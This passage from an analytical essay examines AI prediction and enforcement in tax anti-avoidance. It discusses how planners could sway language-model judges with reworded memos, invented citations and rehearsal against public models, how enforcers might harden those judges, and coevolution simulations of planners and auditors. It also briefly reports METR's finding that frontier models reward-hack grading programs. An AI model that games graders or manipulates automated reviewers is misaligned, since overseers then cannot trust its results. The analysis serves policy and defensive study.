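Employers who wrongly treat workers as contractors usually get away with it because the worker has to sue to challenge the classification. *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* (Davidov, 2024) proposes requiring employers to seek authorisation in advance, with an AI system predicting how likely a court is to find that the worker is an employee. An equivalent rule in tax would withhold the benefit of certain structures until the authority had cleared them, so every user would be examined.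 It would also weaken the deterrent effect of vagueness, because a planner who asks first risks no penalty. Baker and Raskolnikov find that risk-neutral firms benefit from greater legal uncertainty if they act only with a cautious regulator's approval.

### Keeping planners guessing

If prediction helps planners move closer to the line, an enforcer might try to become harder to predict. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would study all of it.

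Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for him. If the employer announces how much each task counts towards his pay, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Under an opaque scheme, the employer announces two possible pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk then works on both tasks to protect himself. He also bears more risk, so the employer must pay him more.

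The tax equivalent would be an enforcer that did not reveal how it weighed market risk against business purpose. If R knew that examiners cared mainly about risk, it could add just enough risk to satisfy them. Without that knowledge, it would be safer to buy a ship that it had some real use for. But opacity works in the model only if the worker has private information and is risk-averse enough, and the employer values balanced effort enough. Risk aversion is the difficult condition in tax, because economists often assume that a large company is nearly indifferent to risk, since its shareholders can spread their investments. Hidden weights would then put the most pressure on individuals and small firms, who are not the enforcer's main worry.

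*Randomness in tax enforcement* (Scotchmer and Slemrod, 1989) models taxpayers who are unsure how much taxable income an auditor would assess. For most values of the model's parameters, increasing this uncertainty leads people to report more income and raises more revenue. Suppose a taxpayer has earned $100,000 but an auditor might put the figure anywhere between $90,000 and $110,000. Reporting $100,000 no longer guarantees avoiding a penalty, so the taxpayer may report a bit more to be safe. In the model, taxpayers may even prefer some randomness if the government returns the extra revenue to them. The model concerns how much income people report, though, and a company designing a tax structure has more ways to respond than someone reporting a single number.

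Deliberate opacity also conflicts with the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. Even when a statute is vague, everyone can read the same text, and courts explain in public how they apply it. An honest taxpayer could neither follow nor dispute hidden weights, while a former official could sell what he knew about them. Dalezman and Lenertz, in *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, accept that clear lines nearly always invite new tax planning, but consider this better than unfairly leaving legitimate planners in uncertainty. Precise prediction also faces a rule-of-law objection. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, criticise replacing general laws with norms that a computer tailors to each person, which is close to what Casey and Niblett propose.

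One compromise is to keep the legal test public and the selection of returns secret, much as the IRS does now, but this kind of secrecy also has limits. Baker and Raskolnikov find that risk-neutral firms are indifferent to uncertainty about detection that comes only from variation in the enforcer's resources. This is because a planner's expected value depends on the average chance of examination, so a 10% chance every year has the same expected value as an equal probability of facing a 0% or 20% chance. Secret selection criteria deter a company only if they stop it from learning how to make examination less likely.

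### Structures unlike any in the old cases

The analysis so far assumes that the predictor works, but predictors learn from litigated cases, and planners are most interested in structures that nobody has litigated. *Law as Data*, a collection on the computational study of law, lists "selective labels", where outcomes are known for only some cases, among the threats to legal prediction. Courts never rule on structures that the enforcer missed or settled, and these may differ from the ones that reached judgment.

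This is less of a problem under an anti-abuse standard than under a specific rule, because the same question, whether the taxpayer's position changed, can be used to make predictions about any structure, old or new. But someone has to answer that question first. Blue J's researchers take their facts from decisions, where a judge has already settled them. A planner with a new structure has to guess whether a judge would treat four steps as one transaction, and the prediction can be no more reliable than that guess.

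The law can also change in ways that can't be predicted from earlier cases. The training data for a predictor built before November 2025 would have included neither *Patel* nor the appeals court's decision in Liberty Global's case. Blue J adds each new decision, which helps it predict later cases but not the decision that changes the law.

A planner who trusts a predictor too much can end up worse off than one who has none. Suppose the predictor gives σ = 0.5, but the true figure is 3 because the structure is new. The planner goes to 8.9 and loses about 36% of the time instead of the expected 2%. The structure's expected value is 4.4, whereas a planner who knew how uncertain the law was could have had 5.4. If the predictor is instead wrong about where the line falls, and courts would strike down this kind of structure at around 8 (still with σ = 0.5), the planner loses 97% of the time and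 the expected value is minus 3.2. An enforcer makes the opposite mistake if it drops a case against a new abusive structure because its predictor rates the structure as hard to beat.

No published test appears to have measured how well an outcome predictor performs on tax structures unlike any in its training cases. A researcher could run one fairly easily by removing every case about one type of shelter from the training data and then having the model predict those cases. Blue J's method measures agreement on randomly held-back cases, which gives little evidence of performance on unfamiliar structures because the training data may contain cases much like the test cases.

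Widespread prediction could also reduce the number of new cases. If both sides expect the same result, they have good reason to settle, and a settlement usually produces no public decision for a predictor to learn from. An enforcer that wants accurate predictions about new structures will therefore have to take some of them to court, including a few it may well lose.

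## Shaping the evidence and the text that a model reads

Blue J's predictors take their facts from finished judgments, but an enforcer's model has to take them from the taxpayer's file, most of which the planner wrote. A planner who knows that a model will read the file can try to meet the standard or try only to get a favorable result from the model, which may be much easier.

### The deal, the record and the wording

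T could change three things before the enforcer's model reads about the two trusts. T could change the transaction itself, for example by holding F's asset for two years and bearing the risk that its price falls. T could change the record of why it took part by adding a memo that calls the asset a promising investment. Or T could change the text without changing the facts it conveys, for example by replacing "scheme" with "arrangement" or citing more authorities.

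Real price risk alters T's economic position, so it may change the correct answer. A memo is evidence whose value depends on whether it is true. A memo that invents a motive falsifies facts and turns avoidance into evasion, but one that exaggerates a real but minor motive is harder to classify. A change of wording alone should have no effect. In the formula for the planner's expected value, taking on risk can lower both p, the chance of examination, and q, the chance of defeat. Improving the file mostly lowers p, because a court will also hear witnesses and see other people's documents.

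American courts have experience with tax plans whose business purpose was added late. In *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner* (1998), Colgate-Palmolive had a capital gain of about $105m, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch proposed a partnership that would generate a loss to offset it. Colgate was reluctant at first, partly because the plan seemed to have no purpose besides saving tax, but then adapted it so that the partnership would also help manage the company's debt. The Third Circuit appeals court still disallowed most of the loss. The partnership had bought notes and sold them 24 days later for what it had paid. The planning papers set out the tax results in detail but had no comparable forecast of the investment's return.

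A planner's model could now write the missing forecast in minutes, so gaps in the paperwork will expose fewer planners than before. But a memo can't change the 24 days shown in the trading records.

### When altering the file pays

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

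In Hardt and colleagues' model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person can then change the features that the rule uses, at a known cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected makes the change only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it should anticipate these changes when it sets the rule. For example, a school that judges applicants by how many books their families own, and knows what books cost, can require more books than an unqualified applicant's family would find worth buying. For one broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally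 intractable.

Now suppose that the enforcer's model reads every file and its approval is final. If the model rejects T's structure, T repays the $10m saving plus a 40% penalty, so approval is worth $14m to T. Assume rewriting the business-purpose memo costs $5,000 and taking on real market risk costs $2m. The table also deducts the $0.5m cost of designing and running the structure.

| What the model requires | What T does | Extra cost | T's gain | Smallest tax saving that makes the structure worthwhile |
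|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing purpose | Rewrites the memo | $5,000 | $9.495m | $505,000 |
| A real change in economic position | Takes on market risk | $2m | $7.5m | $2.5m |
| Both | Does both | $2.005m | $7.495m | $2.505m |

The memo is worth writing if it raises T's chance of approval by more than one in 2,800, so a planner can profit from even a slight weakness in the model. Taking on market risk is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than one in seven. T would still accept the risk if doing so secured approval, but a taxpayer who stood to save less than $2.5m in tax would not. This assumes that the cost of the risk is fixed. If it is instead always a fifth of the tax saved, structures become worthwhile at a tax saving of $625,000, and the requirement to bear market risk deters far fewer people.

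In the example, meeting the purpose half of the economic substance test accounts for only 0.25% of the cost of passing. An enforcer's model should therefore give stated purposes almost no weight and infer purpose from conduct. The treaty test is more vulnerable to shaped evidence because it has no separate requirement of economic change, although authorities can still infer purpose from the circumstances.

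Planners can also manipulate evidence about the economic half, though less easily. R's adviser can make a profit forecast more optimistic. The seller's promise to R is more serious because it removes a risk that the contract still shows. But concealing that promise is evasion, and the seller's copy of the email could reveal it.

Requiring costly evidence also burdens honest taxpayers. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this the social burden, which is what people who deserve acceptance must spend to get it. If the enforcer's model approved deductions only for ships held for five years, a company with a good commercial reason to sell after three would have to wait or lose its deduction.

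The burden is also uneven. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that the reassuring result of Hardt and colleagues no longer holds when groups differ in how easily they can alter their features. The decision-maker can't tell whether a good file comes from someone who deserves to pass or from someone who can improve a file cheaply. A large company with its own tax department and models might produce an excellent memo for $50, while a small firm with a real business purpose might have nothing in writing. A model that rewarded good memos would approve the large company over the small firm, even if only the small firm deserved to pass.

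### How much wording sways a model

Most experiments on shaping the text a model reads concern models that judge answers to ordinary questions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave five current language models pairs of answers and asked which was better. They then made changes that should not affect the choice, such as giving one answer an emotional tone, an invented citation or padding. On maths and science questions, where both answers were correct but one was clearer, the models chose the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time before the changes and 77% to 84% afterwards.

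Some weaknesses have nearly disappeared in newer models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most six in 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models. But models still react to tone and citations at least as strongly as before. The size of the effect of tone is uncertain because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, which is a valid reason to mark it down.

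*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that invented citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of each text-generating model it tested. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that strong models remain highly susceptible to several. Yet models can be good at noticing a change of substance. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* inserted faulty reasoning into the better answer, two of Anthropic's models caught it 93% and 97% of the time.

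A change can also have the opposite effect from the one a planner expects. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight cheaper models that return a probability instead of writing text, and these marked answers down for containing an invented citation. When the citation was in the better answer, the typical model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. A planner who added authorities to a memo might therefore make it less convincing, and would need to test the change first.

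Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study a setting closer to a tax examination. They asked 20 model set-ups to decide 15 appeals, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, on which the judges had disagreed. Each model ruled first on the facts alone, then again after reading an argument for the other side. Large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed between 7% and 19% of their rulings, and the smaller or openly released models changed between 29% and 93%.

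Not every change was a mistake, because the cases were hard and a judge should listen to arguments. But a tax file usually resembles this one-sided test, since nobody has written the case against the structure. Anthropic's models reversed 11% to 44% of their rulings when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, but 55% to 88% when it also contained their earlier ruling. An enforcer that lets taxpayers respond to a model's provisional finding should probably have the model consider the response in a fresh session.

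Good legal style is a poor guide to the quality of the analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an official Polish examining committee marked judgments that models wrote for a professional legal examination. The committee rated the style and language very highly, but the analysis was shallow even though the models had access to many precedents. In the Shelter Check tests, too, a favourable legal analysis made some models more likely to call a strategy correct.

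None of these experiments used a real tax file, where the rates could be higher or lower. But a memo can pay for itself with an improvement of one in 2,800, so even a small effect from wording would interest planners.

### Gaming a grader without meaning to

A planner can mislead the enforcer's model without intending to. Suppose T's adviser tells a model to keep revising a file until a second model approves it. Adding a new paragraph may turn out to win approval as easily as T's taking on a new risk, and the paragraph takes almost no effort to add.

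Models already behave this way when a program grades their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models raised their scores by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% at a broader set, so how often it happens depends heavily on the task. An adviser might not notice the problem in a file that reads well.

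While preparing Shelter Check, the experts revised its legal analyses to answer every valid objection. Afterwards, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all 193 steps as viable. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 185, and some of its remaining objections made no sense. These analyses were sound, but a planner could revise a bad one in the same way, and the models' leniency towards strategies designed to fail suggests that they would often accept the result.

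This rehearsal is also cheap. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments. A tax file is much longer than their test questions, but even at 100 times the highest price, testing 1,000 drafts would cost about $730.

### What the defences cost

Records from third parties are the hardest for a planner to alter. T can rewrite its own memo, but the bank's records will still show that T paid $5m and got $5m back, and F's records will show who originally bought the asset. T would need an accomplice to change these records, and the accomplice might later reveal the change. Rehearsing on a public model doesn't help with documents that someone else wrote.

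But third-party data is expensive to collect and incomplete. The billions of information returns that the IRS receives mostly report amounts, so they would not include the seller's emailed promise to R. To get that email, an examiner has to suspect it exists and demand it from the seller, who may be abroad. Broader reporting duties would capture more information but raise costs for every bank and business that had to comply.

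Several different models could check the same file. If a misleading memo fools each of three models 30% of the time, it fools all three only 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they have exactly the same weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models and probability models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. This overlap isn't surprising, because many of the probability models are adapted language models, but it suggests that buying models from three companies gives much less protection than three independent models would.

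Using more models also produces more false positives. If each of three models independently flags 5% of legitimate files and the enforcer examines any file that at least one of them flags, it will examine about 14% of legitimate files. Running the extra models costs little compared with examining the taxpayers they wrongly flag.

One alternative is to combine language models with a logic program. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns Chinese criminal statutes into logical conditions. Two language models extract the facts, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, and the logic program checks whether those facts meet the conditions. Misleading material that should not have changed the result fooled GPT-5.2 alone in 56% of cases and the combined system in 50%. The system costs only about $0.08 a case, but the improvement is modest, and the paper leaves open-textured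 norms to future work.

A second model could also argue the enforcer's side, so that the judging model reads arguments from both sides, but the quality of the advocates would still matter. When Suttle and Lillis had the large commercial models judge opposing arguments, the strongest advocate model beat the weakest in roughly 66% to 79% of cases, depending on the judging model. An enforcer with a weak advocate would therefore lose cases it should win. Swapping the order of the two arguments also changed 11% to 18% of those models' rulings, so the enforcer would need to run each case in both orders and refer it to a person if the results differed.

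Keeping the criteria secret costs little and may make cautious taxpayers more careful, but it does less to prevent rehearsal. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Examinations take years, which slows that learning, but a planner can use a public model as a substitute for the secret one. If the same text tends to influence different models in the same way, a draft that gets a favorable result from the public model has a fair chance of getting one from the enforcer's, and even a poor substitute is good enough for a $5,000 memo.

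Human review of a random sample of approved files would show whether planners were fooling the model. If 2% of approved files depended on a misleading memo, a sample of 200 would contain at least one 98% of the time. At 20 hours a file, the review would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two examiners working for a year. But it would do little to deter T. Even if examiners reviewed 5% of approved files and always defeated T's structure when they found it, T's expected gain would fall only from about $9.5m to $8.8m.

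Reviewers can be swayed too. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which fake references and rich formatting influenced people as well as models. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may also lean towards it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that any single answer, even a bad or random one, can anchor a judge's thinking. They discuss an American appellate judge who asked chatbots about the word "landscaping" and listed manipulation by litigants among his concerns about using models. They recommend software that shows many outputs side by side, so that a judge can see how much they vary.

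An examiner could use the same approach on a tax file by having a model judge ten versions of it that state the same facts in different words. If the verdict changed, the examiner would know not to rely on it. The enforcer could also send human reviewers the cases the model was least certain about. Among the probability models, 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence changed after an irrelevant alteration, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. But emotional tone and invented citations could overturn confident verdicts too, so the enforcer would still need to include some confidently approved files in its random sample.

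## What happens when planners and enforcers keep adapting

A planner who gets a file past the enforcer's model this year may face a different model next year, because the enforcer can retrain it on the structures it missed. The planner can then change the structure again. *Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis* (Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues, 2015) describes one round of this contest from before anyone had capable AI. After the IRS issued a notice disallowing the benefits of a shelter called Distressed Asset Debt, which used partnerships, a nearly identical shelter that used trusts quickly appeared. T's two trusts seem to be a version of that second shelter.

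Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, have tried to simulate the contest. They use coevolution, a method in which two populations, here planners and auditors, adapt to each other's latest moves.

### A hotel and a promissory note

The simulations mostly search for one known scheme, Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis, or iBOB, which exploits a provision for people who buy into a partnership. American partnerships generally pay no income tax and pass their gains on to the partners, so the law tracks each partner's share of the basis in whatever the partnership owns. Suppose a partnership's building has risen in value and someone buys a partner's share at full price. Without an adjustment, when the partnership sells the building, the buyer would owe tax on a gain that arose before he joined, even though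 the seller of the share has normally already paid tax on that gain. Section 754 of the tax code lets the partnership elect to raise the buyer's share of the basis to match the price he paid.

In iBOB, the same person controls the buyer and the seller. Hemberg and colleagues use small round figures, which could stand for thousands or millions of dollars.

1. Mr Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. JonesCo's share of the hotel is worth $198 and has a basis of $119. If NewCo sold the hotel now, JonesCo's share of the taxable gain would be $79, and nearly all of that would pass to Jones.
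2. FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for $198. Tax on a sale by instalments falls due only as the payments arrive, and FamilyTrust doesn't intend to make any.
3. Because of a section 754 election, FamilyTrust's share of the basis in the hotel becomes $198.
4. NewCo sells the hotel to a Mr Brown for $200. FamilyTrust's share of the price is $198 and its basis is $198, so the taxable gain is zero.

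Jones controlled almost all of the hotel both before and after the second step. The note is in effect a debt he owes himself. But an examiner who looked at the steps one at a time would see a sale on credit, a routine election and a sale to an outsider.

### Schemes against score sheets

An MIT thesis, *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search* (2014), had already used a program to search for the transactions that saved the most tax. The program found both iBOB and Son of BOSS, but the simulation had no auditor that adapted in response. Hemberg and colleagues' system, STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics), added an adapting auditor.

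Each scheme in STEALTH starts as a list of whole numbers, which a grammar converts into transactions. To choose one of the five parties, for example, the program divides the next number by five and uses the remainder, so 11 leaves 1 and selects NewCo. The grammar allows 2,500 different transactions, and therefore about six million ordered pairs, though many are impossible. A simulator checks that each party owns what it is selling, moves the assets, adjusts the basis and calculates the tax.

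Each auditor in the model is a score sheet, which Rosen and colleagues based on IRS notices. A sheet gives a weight to each type of suspicious event, and the weights add up to one because audit resources are limited. If a sheet gives a weight of 0.6 to sales of property for a promissory note, a scheme with one such sale and nothing else suspicious scores 0.6 and keeps 40% of its value.

The researchers ran the contest 100 times, with 100 schemes and 100 score sheets evolving over 100 generations. They tested each scheme against half of the score sheets, and each score sheet against half of the schemes. The more successful schemes and score sheets were more likely to supply the next generation, with some random changes.

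In the first experiment, the sheets had no entry for iBOB. They could score only three cruder events: a sale of the hotel itself for a promissory note, a transaction between a partnership and its direct owner, and a transaction between a partnership and an owner two levels up. Planners began with schemes of these kinds, and the auditors learned to score them heavily. iBOB took over only after that, so enforcement against the crude schemes helped make the subtle one worth using. The search found iBOB in 34% of the runs. In the others, the auditors suppressed the early schemes and the planners stopped making progress, or the advantage alternated between the two sides until the run ended. Hemberg and colleagues expect that most runs would reach iBOB if they lasted longer.

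In the second experiment, the sheets could also include a weight for iBOB. They then covered every profitable scheme from the start, and the planners never gained an advantage.

The third experiment used the same four events, but the researchers forced the lowest weight on each score sheet to zero, so every auditor had a blind spot. Planners moved to whichever scheme the auditors were ignoring. The auditors then shifted weight towards that scheme, which left another unchecked, and the advantage kept swinging between planners and auditors. New schemes spread quickly while the score sheets adapted more slowly, a pattern that Hemberg and colleagues say mirrors real audits. They designed the experiment to produce oscillation, so although it is good evidence that a permanent blind spot can cause oscillation, it is very weak evidence that real tax systems oscillate.

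They also tested a longer chain of ownership, with two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel. If FamilyTrust buys a share of the partnership that directly owns the hotel, the scheme still works. If it buys a share further up the chain, the election doesn't change the hotel's basis and Jones saves nothing. The search found only the first version, which suggests that the simulator handles this part of partnership tax correctly, but the researchers had thought of both versions beforehand.

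The auditor's payoff is a bigger problem. It rewards score sheets that give high scores to transactions with little taxable gain, so the simulation treats low tax as a sign of abuse. The simulation also contains no honest taxpayers whose complaints or legal fees would count against a sheet that flagged too much. Hemberg and colleagues say their view of transactions, audits and tax law is very simplified, and they had not yet compared the schemes with real tax returns or shown them to outside experts.

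They also warn that the search can stall if the auditors become too strict. When every scheme fails equally badly, the planners can't tell which changes are improvements. A real enforcer could use this effect by rejecting schemes without revealing the model's score.

### Language models on both sides

In another MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) replaced both populations with agents built on language models. The planner generates transactions meant to reduce both tax and suspicion, and the auditor generates patterns meant to detect avoidance. The planner consistently found iBOB and also found variants that Bhattacharya calls more effective than the known ones. As the planner changed its approach, the auditor made its patterns more specific, and the advantage shifted back and forth between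 them.

Bhattacharya, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2026) describe a later version in *A Hybrid LLM-Coevolution Framework to Generate Abusive Tax Strategies*, which they presented at the EvoStar conference. According to the conference programme (EvoStar, 2026), an evolutionary algorithm selects which strategies and audit patterns survive, while a language model rewrites both in ordinary language and assesses how closely a pattern matches a transaction. The researchers argue that the evolutionary search makes up for the model's "shallow knowledge" of tax, and that with the model they do not need to translate the law into code.

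That work was a serious bottleneck in earlier systems, so removing it is progress. But hand-written code calculated the basis exactly. If a language model is now used to determine what a transaction achieves, its mistakes can affect which strategies survive. The models in the Shelter Check tests often accepted strategies that couldn't work, so a tax lawyer should check a "more effective" variant before anyone relies on it. iBOB is also a publicly documented scheme that may have been in the models' training data, and finding variants of it is probably easier than inventing an unrelated structure.

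Matching by similarity helps the auditor too. A pattern written for partnerships may also catch a close copy that uses trusts, which an exact description would miss. However, the stranger who buys a partnership share at full price looks a lot like FamilyTrust. Both buy a share, benefit from a section 754 election and then see the partnership sell its building, but only the stranger paid real money to somebody else.

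In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Moskal and colleagues (2025) simulated opposing teams in a cyber-security scenario. When both teams adapted, their performance fluctuated, but with less extreme highs and lows than when only one adapted. With only one team adapting, performance reached higher peaks and stayed there longer. If tax works the same way, tests in which only the planner's model searches, like most of those published so far, overstate what a planner could keep against an enforcer that responds. They may be more accurate when the enforcer rarely updates its methods.

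*Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which the Japanese company Sakana used language models to produce programs for Core War, a competitive programming game from the 1980s. The programs had to defeat a growing history of opponents, not just the latest ones. STEALTH's auditors face only the current schemes, so planners can return to an old scheme once the auditors have shifted weight away from it. A tax authority normally keeps its old cases. With a language model, it could check each new return against all of them fairly cheaply, although people would still have to examine whatever the model flagged. Planners would then have to keep finding new schemes instead of reusing old ones.

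### What each swing is worth

Either side can gain overall from an oscillation between planners and enforcers. If planners copy a new scheme within a year and the enforcer takes five years to recognise it, planners hold the advantage most of the time, even though the enforcer always catches up. The size of the gain or loss depends mostly on what happens to the tax saved in the meantime.

In STEALTH, a scheme's payoff in one generation is final. Suppose T uses a structure every year and saves $10m each time, and the IRS learns to recognise it after five years. By the simulation's logic, T would keep all $50m. The same would be true if Congress responded with a specific rule that applied only to future years. Under an anti-abuse standard, the IRS can go back to the returns that are still open, usually the last three. If it examines all three and wins 80% of the time, with a 40% penalty, T can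 expect to repay

3 × 0.8 × 1.4 × $10m = $33.6m

T keeps $16.4m, before the cost of the structure. If the IRS had needed only three years, T would have saved $30m but lost $3.6m overall. T gains only if the IRS takes more than three years to recognise the structure. So an enforcer that adapts more slowly than planners can still deter them, provided it catches up before the returns close and has the staff to reopen them.

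This ability to look back is one of the main advantages of a standard over a rule when planners and enforcers adapt quickly, and none of the MIT simulations appears to include it. Including it would reduce the value of the planners' head start. It would also give them a reason to change structures often, since the IRS would have to recognise each one separately before the deadline.

### Audit patterns work like rules

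Rosen and colleagues compare designing a tax shelter to getting around "no backsies", a children's rule about queues. A child may let a friend into the queue in front of her but not behind her, because she should share the extra wait. To get around the rule, she lets her friend in and steps out, and the friend then lets her back in, in front of the friend. Each child has only let somebody in ahead of her, so a teacher checking a list of forbidden moves would find nothing wrong, but a teacher who compared the queue before and after would immediately see that the friend had been added behind the first child.

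The auditors in these simulations check for listed patterns of particular steps, as a specific tax rule does, even when a language model writes and matches the patterns. No published simulation appears to let the auditor assess what a transaction changed apart from tax, or why the taxpayer took part. The oscillation may therefore result from the kind of detector and have little to do with anti-abuse standards.

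Suppose planners have n equally valuable schemes, each with its own telltale event, and the auditor divides its weights evenly among them. Each scheme scores 1/n, so the planner keeps 1 − 1/n of the saving. With four schemes that is 75%, and with 20 it is 95%. Each new scheme makes the auditor weaker against all the others. If an auditor could instead recognise a lack of substance in 60% of structures, whatever their form, planners would keep 40% of the saving (again ignoring penalties) however many schemes they had.

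But that 60% probably wouldn't last. Planners would look for whatever the auditor failed to recognise, perhaps an optimistic forecast or a better memo on business purpose. If the auditor accepted those too easily, it would have a blind spot much like the zero weight in STEALTH's third experiment, and the advantage could start shifting between planners and enforcers again. More hopefully, the auditor might accept only real market risk, which costs planners far more than a memo.

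### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

A researcher could test this by running the same planners against two types of auditor. The first would write patterns, as in Bhattacharya's thesis. The second would get the text of the economic substance doctrine and decide whether each structure met it. Both would use the same language model, examine the same number of files in each round, and be able to learn from earlier rounds.

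The simulator would calculate the tax with hand-written code. It would also record every party's wealth and risk, excluding tax effects, before and after each transaction, which would give the researcher a measure of economic change that didn't depend on either auditor's opinion. The auditors would see only the file the planner chose to submit, including its memos and forecasts. Some files would leave out an important document, such as the seller's promise to R.

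The simulated economy would also need honest transactions that look suspicious, such as the stranger's purchase of a partnership share. The auditor would lose points for blocking one. Once the contest had settled, the researcher could introduce trusts and see how long each auditor took to recognise old schemes rebuilt with them.

The main results should be the tax lost to structures without substance, averaged over the later rounds, and the cost to honest taxpayers. Tax lawyers who don't know which auditor approved a structure should also review a sample, because a measure of wealth and risk can't settle every question of purpose.

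| Result with the purpose auditor | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Losses stay low while they swing under the pattern auditor | The oscillation came from using patterns |
| Losses swing, and planners mainly change the paperwork | The auditor relies too much on what the file claims |
| Losses swing, and planners keep changing the steps | The auditor is recognising familiar schemes, not judging substance |
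| Losses stay low, but honest deals fail often | The auditor has become too suspicious |

The experiment need not be very expensive. One run with 20 planners, each facing ten auditors over 100 rounds, would take 20,000 judgments. At the highest price in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 100 runs would cost about $15,000, or $150,000 if each file cost ten times as much to read. Adding the second type of auditor would double either figure, and the planners' model use and the lawyers' time would be extra.

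### Google's test of primary purpose

Google Search already uses software to apply a purpose test to pages that are often written by software. Its spam policies describe practices that can get a page ranked lower or removed from the results. Before March 2024, one of these policies covered automatically generated text intended to manipulate rankings. Google said it had become harder to tell whether software alone had produced a page. The replacement policy, on "scaled content abuse", covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether people or software wrote them. The old policy also mentioned purpose, so the main change was to drop the requirement that the text be automatically generated.

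Google enforces its policies with automated systems and penalties imposed by human reviewers. In April 2024 it announced that users would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content. That figure also reflected changes to its ranking systems since 2022. Because of this, and because Google did not publish the underlying data, outsiders can't tell how much the purpose test contributed.

Independent measurements don't settle the question. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked product-review searches for a year, before the new policy, and found that Google's updates improved the results only temporarily, which resembles the swings in STEALTH. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new online articles but only about one in seven of those that appeared in Google's results. The same year Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, studied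 600,000 high-ranking pages and found almost no relationship between a page's share of AI text and its position in the results.

Both 2025 findings fit the explanation that Google penalises worthless pages regardless of who wrote them, but they also fit the explanation that weak websites rank badly for other reasons. Both firms used error-prone AI detectors to measure authorship, whereas Google's policy depends on purpose. No public study seems to have measured how often Google judges purpose correctly.

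Google's related policy on site reputation abuse changed in a way that tax lawyers would recognise. Some publishers let another company put pages, such as discount coupons, on a trusted website so that the pages benefit from the site's reputation. In March 2024 Google announced a ban on this practice where the publisher had little involvement and the purpose was to manipulate rankings. It then reviewed arrangements in which publishers had some involvement, for example through licensing deals or part-ownership, and decided in November 2024 that no amount of involvement would excuse the practice. This removed a factor that publishers could satisfy by restructuring their contracts.

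The stricter version led the European Commission to open an inquiry in November 2025 into whether the policy treats news publishers unfairly under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting sites for earning money from commercial partners in a common and legitimate way. Google defended the policy as protection against spam. The Commission aimed to finish the inquiry within 12 months.

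Tax authorities could face the same pressures of volume and speed. When a model can cheaply produce another thousand pages or another version of a trust, a test tied to one method of production soon becomes easy to avoid. Planners also have a reason to manufacture any published sign of good purpose, such as a publisher's involvement or a memo in R's file. If the enforcer then ignores that sign, honest businesses that relied on it will suffer.

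The comparison with Google is weaker on evidence and penalties. Google can read the page it is judging, compare it with the rest of the web and see how users respond, while much of the evidence about T's purpose is private. A publisher that Google demotes loses future visitors but usually keeps what it has already earned, so a short-lived scheme can still be profitable. T may have to pay several years of back tax with penalties. Google also has more control over its rules, since it writes its own policy, applies it and hears the first appeal. It took about eight months to remove the loophole in its site-reputation policy. The IRS can't rewrite section 7701(o), and T can go to court if the IRS's model rejects its structure.

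## Turning a model's suspicion into a binding decision

A structure is usually years old when a court judges it, and the delay can help the enforcer. A planner who uses a structure in 2026 can test the file only against models that exist in 2026. The IRS can read the same file with a model from 2029, and a court can see documents that neither model had. By then the planner can't go back and hold the asset longer or take on more risk.

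### How long a return stays open

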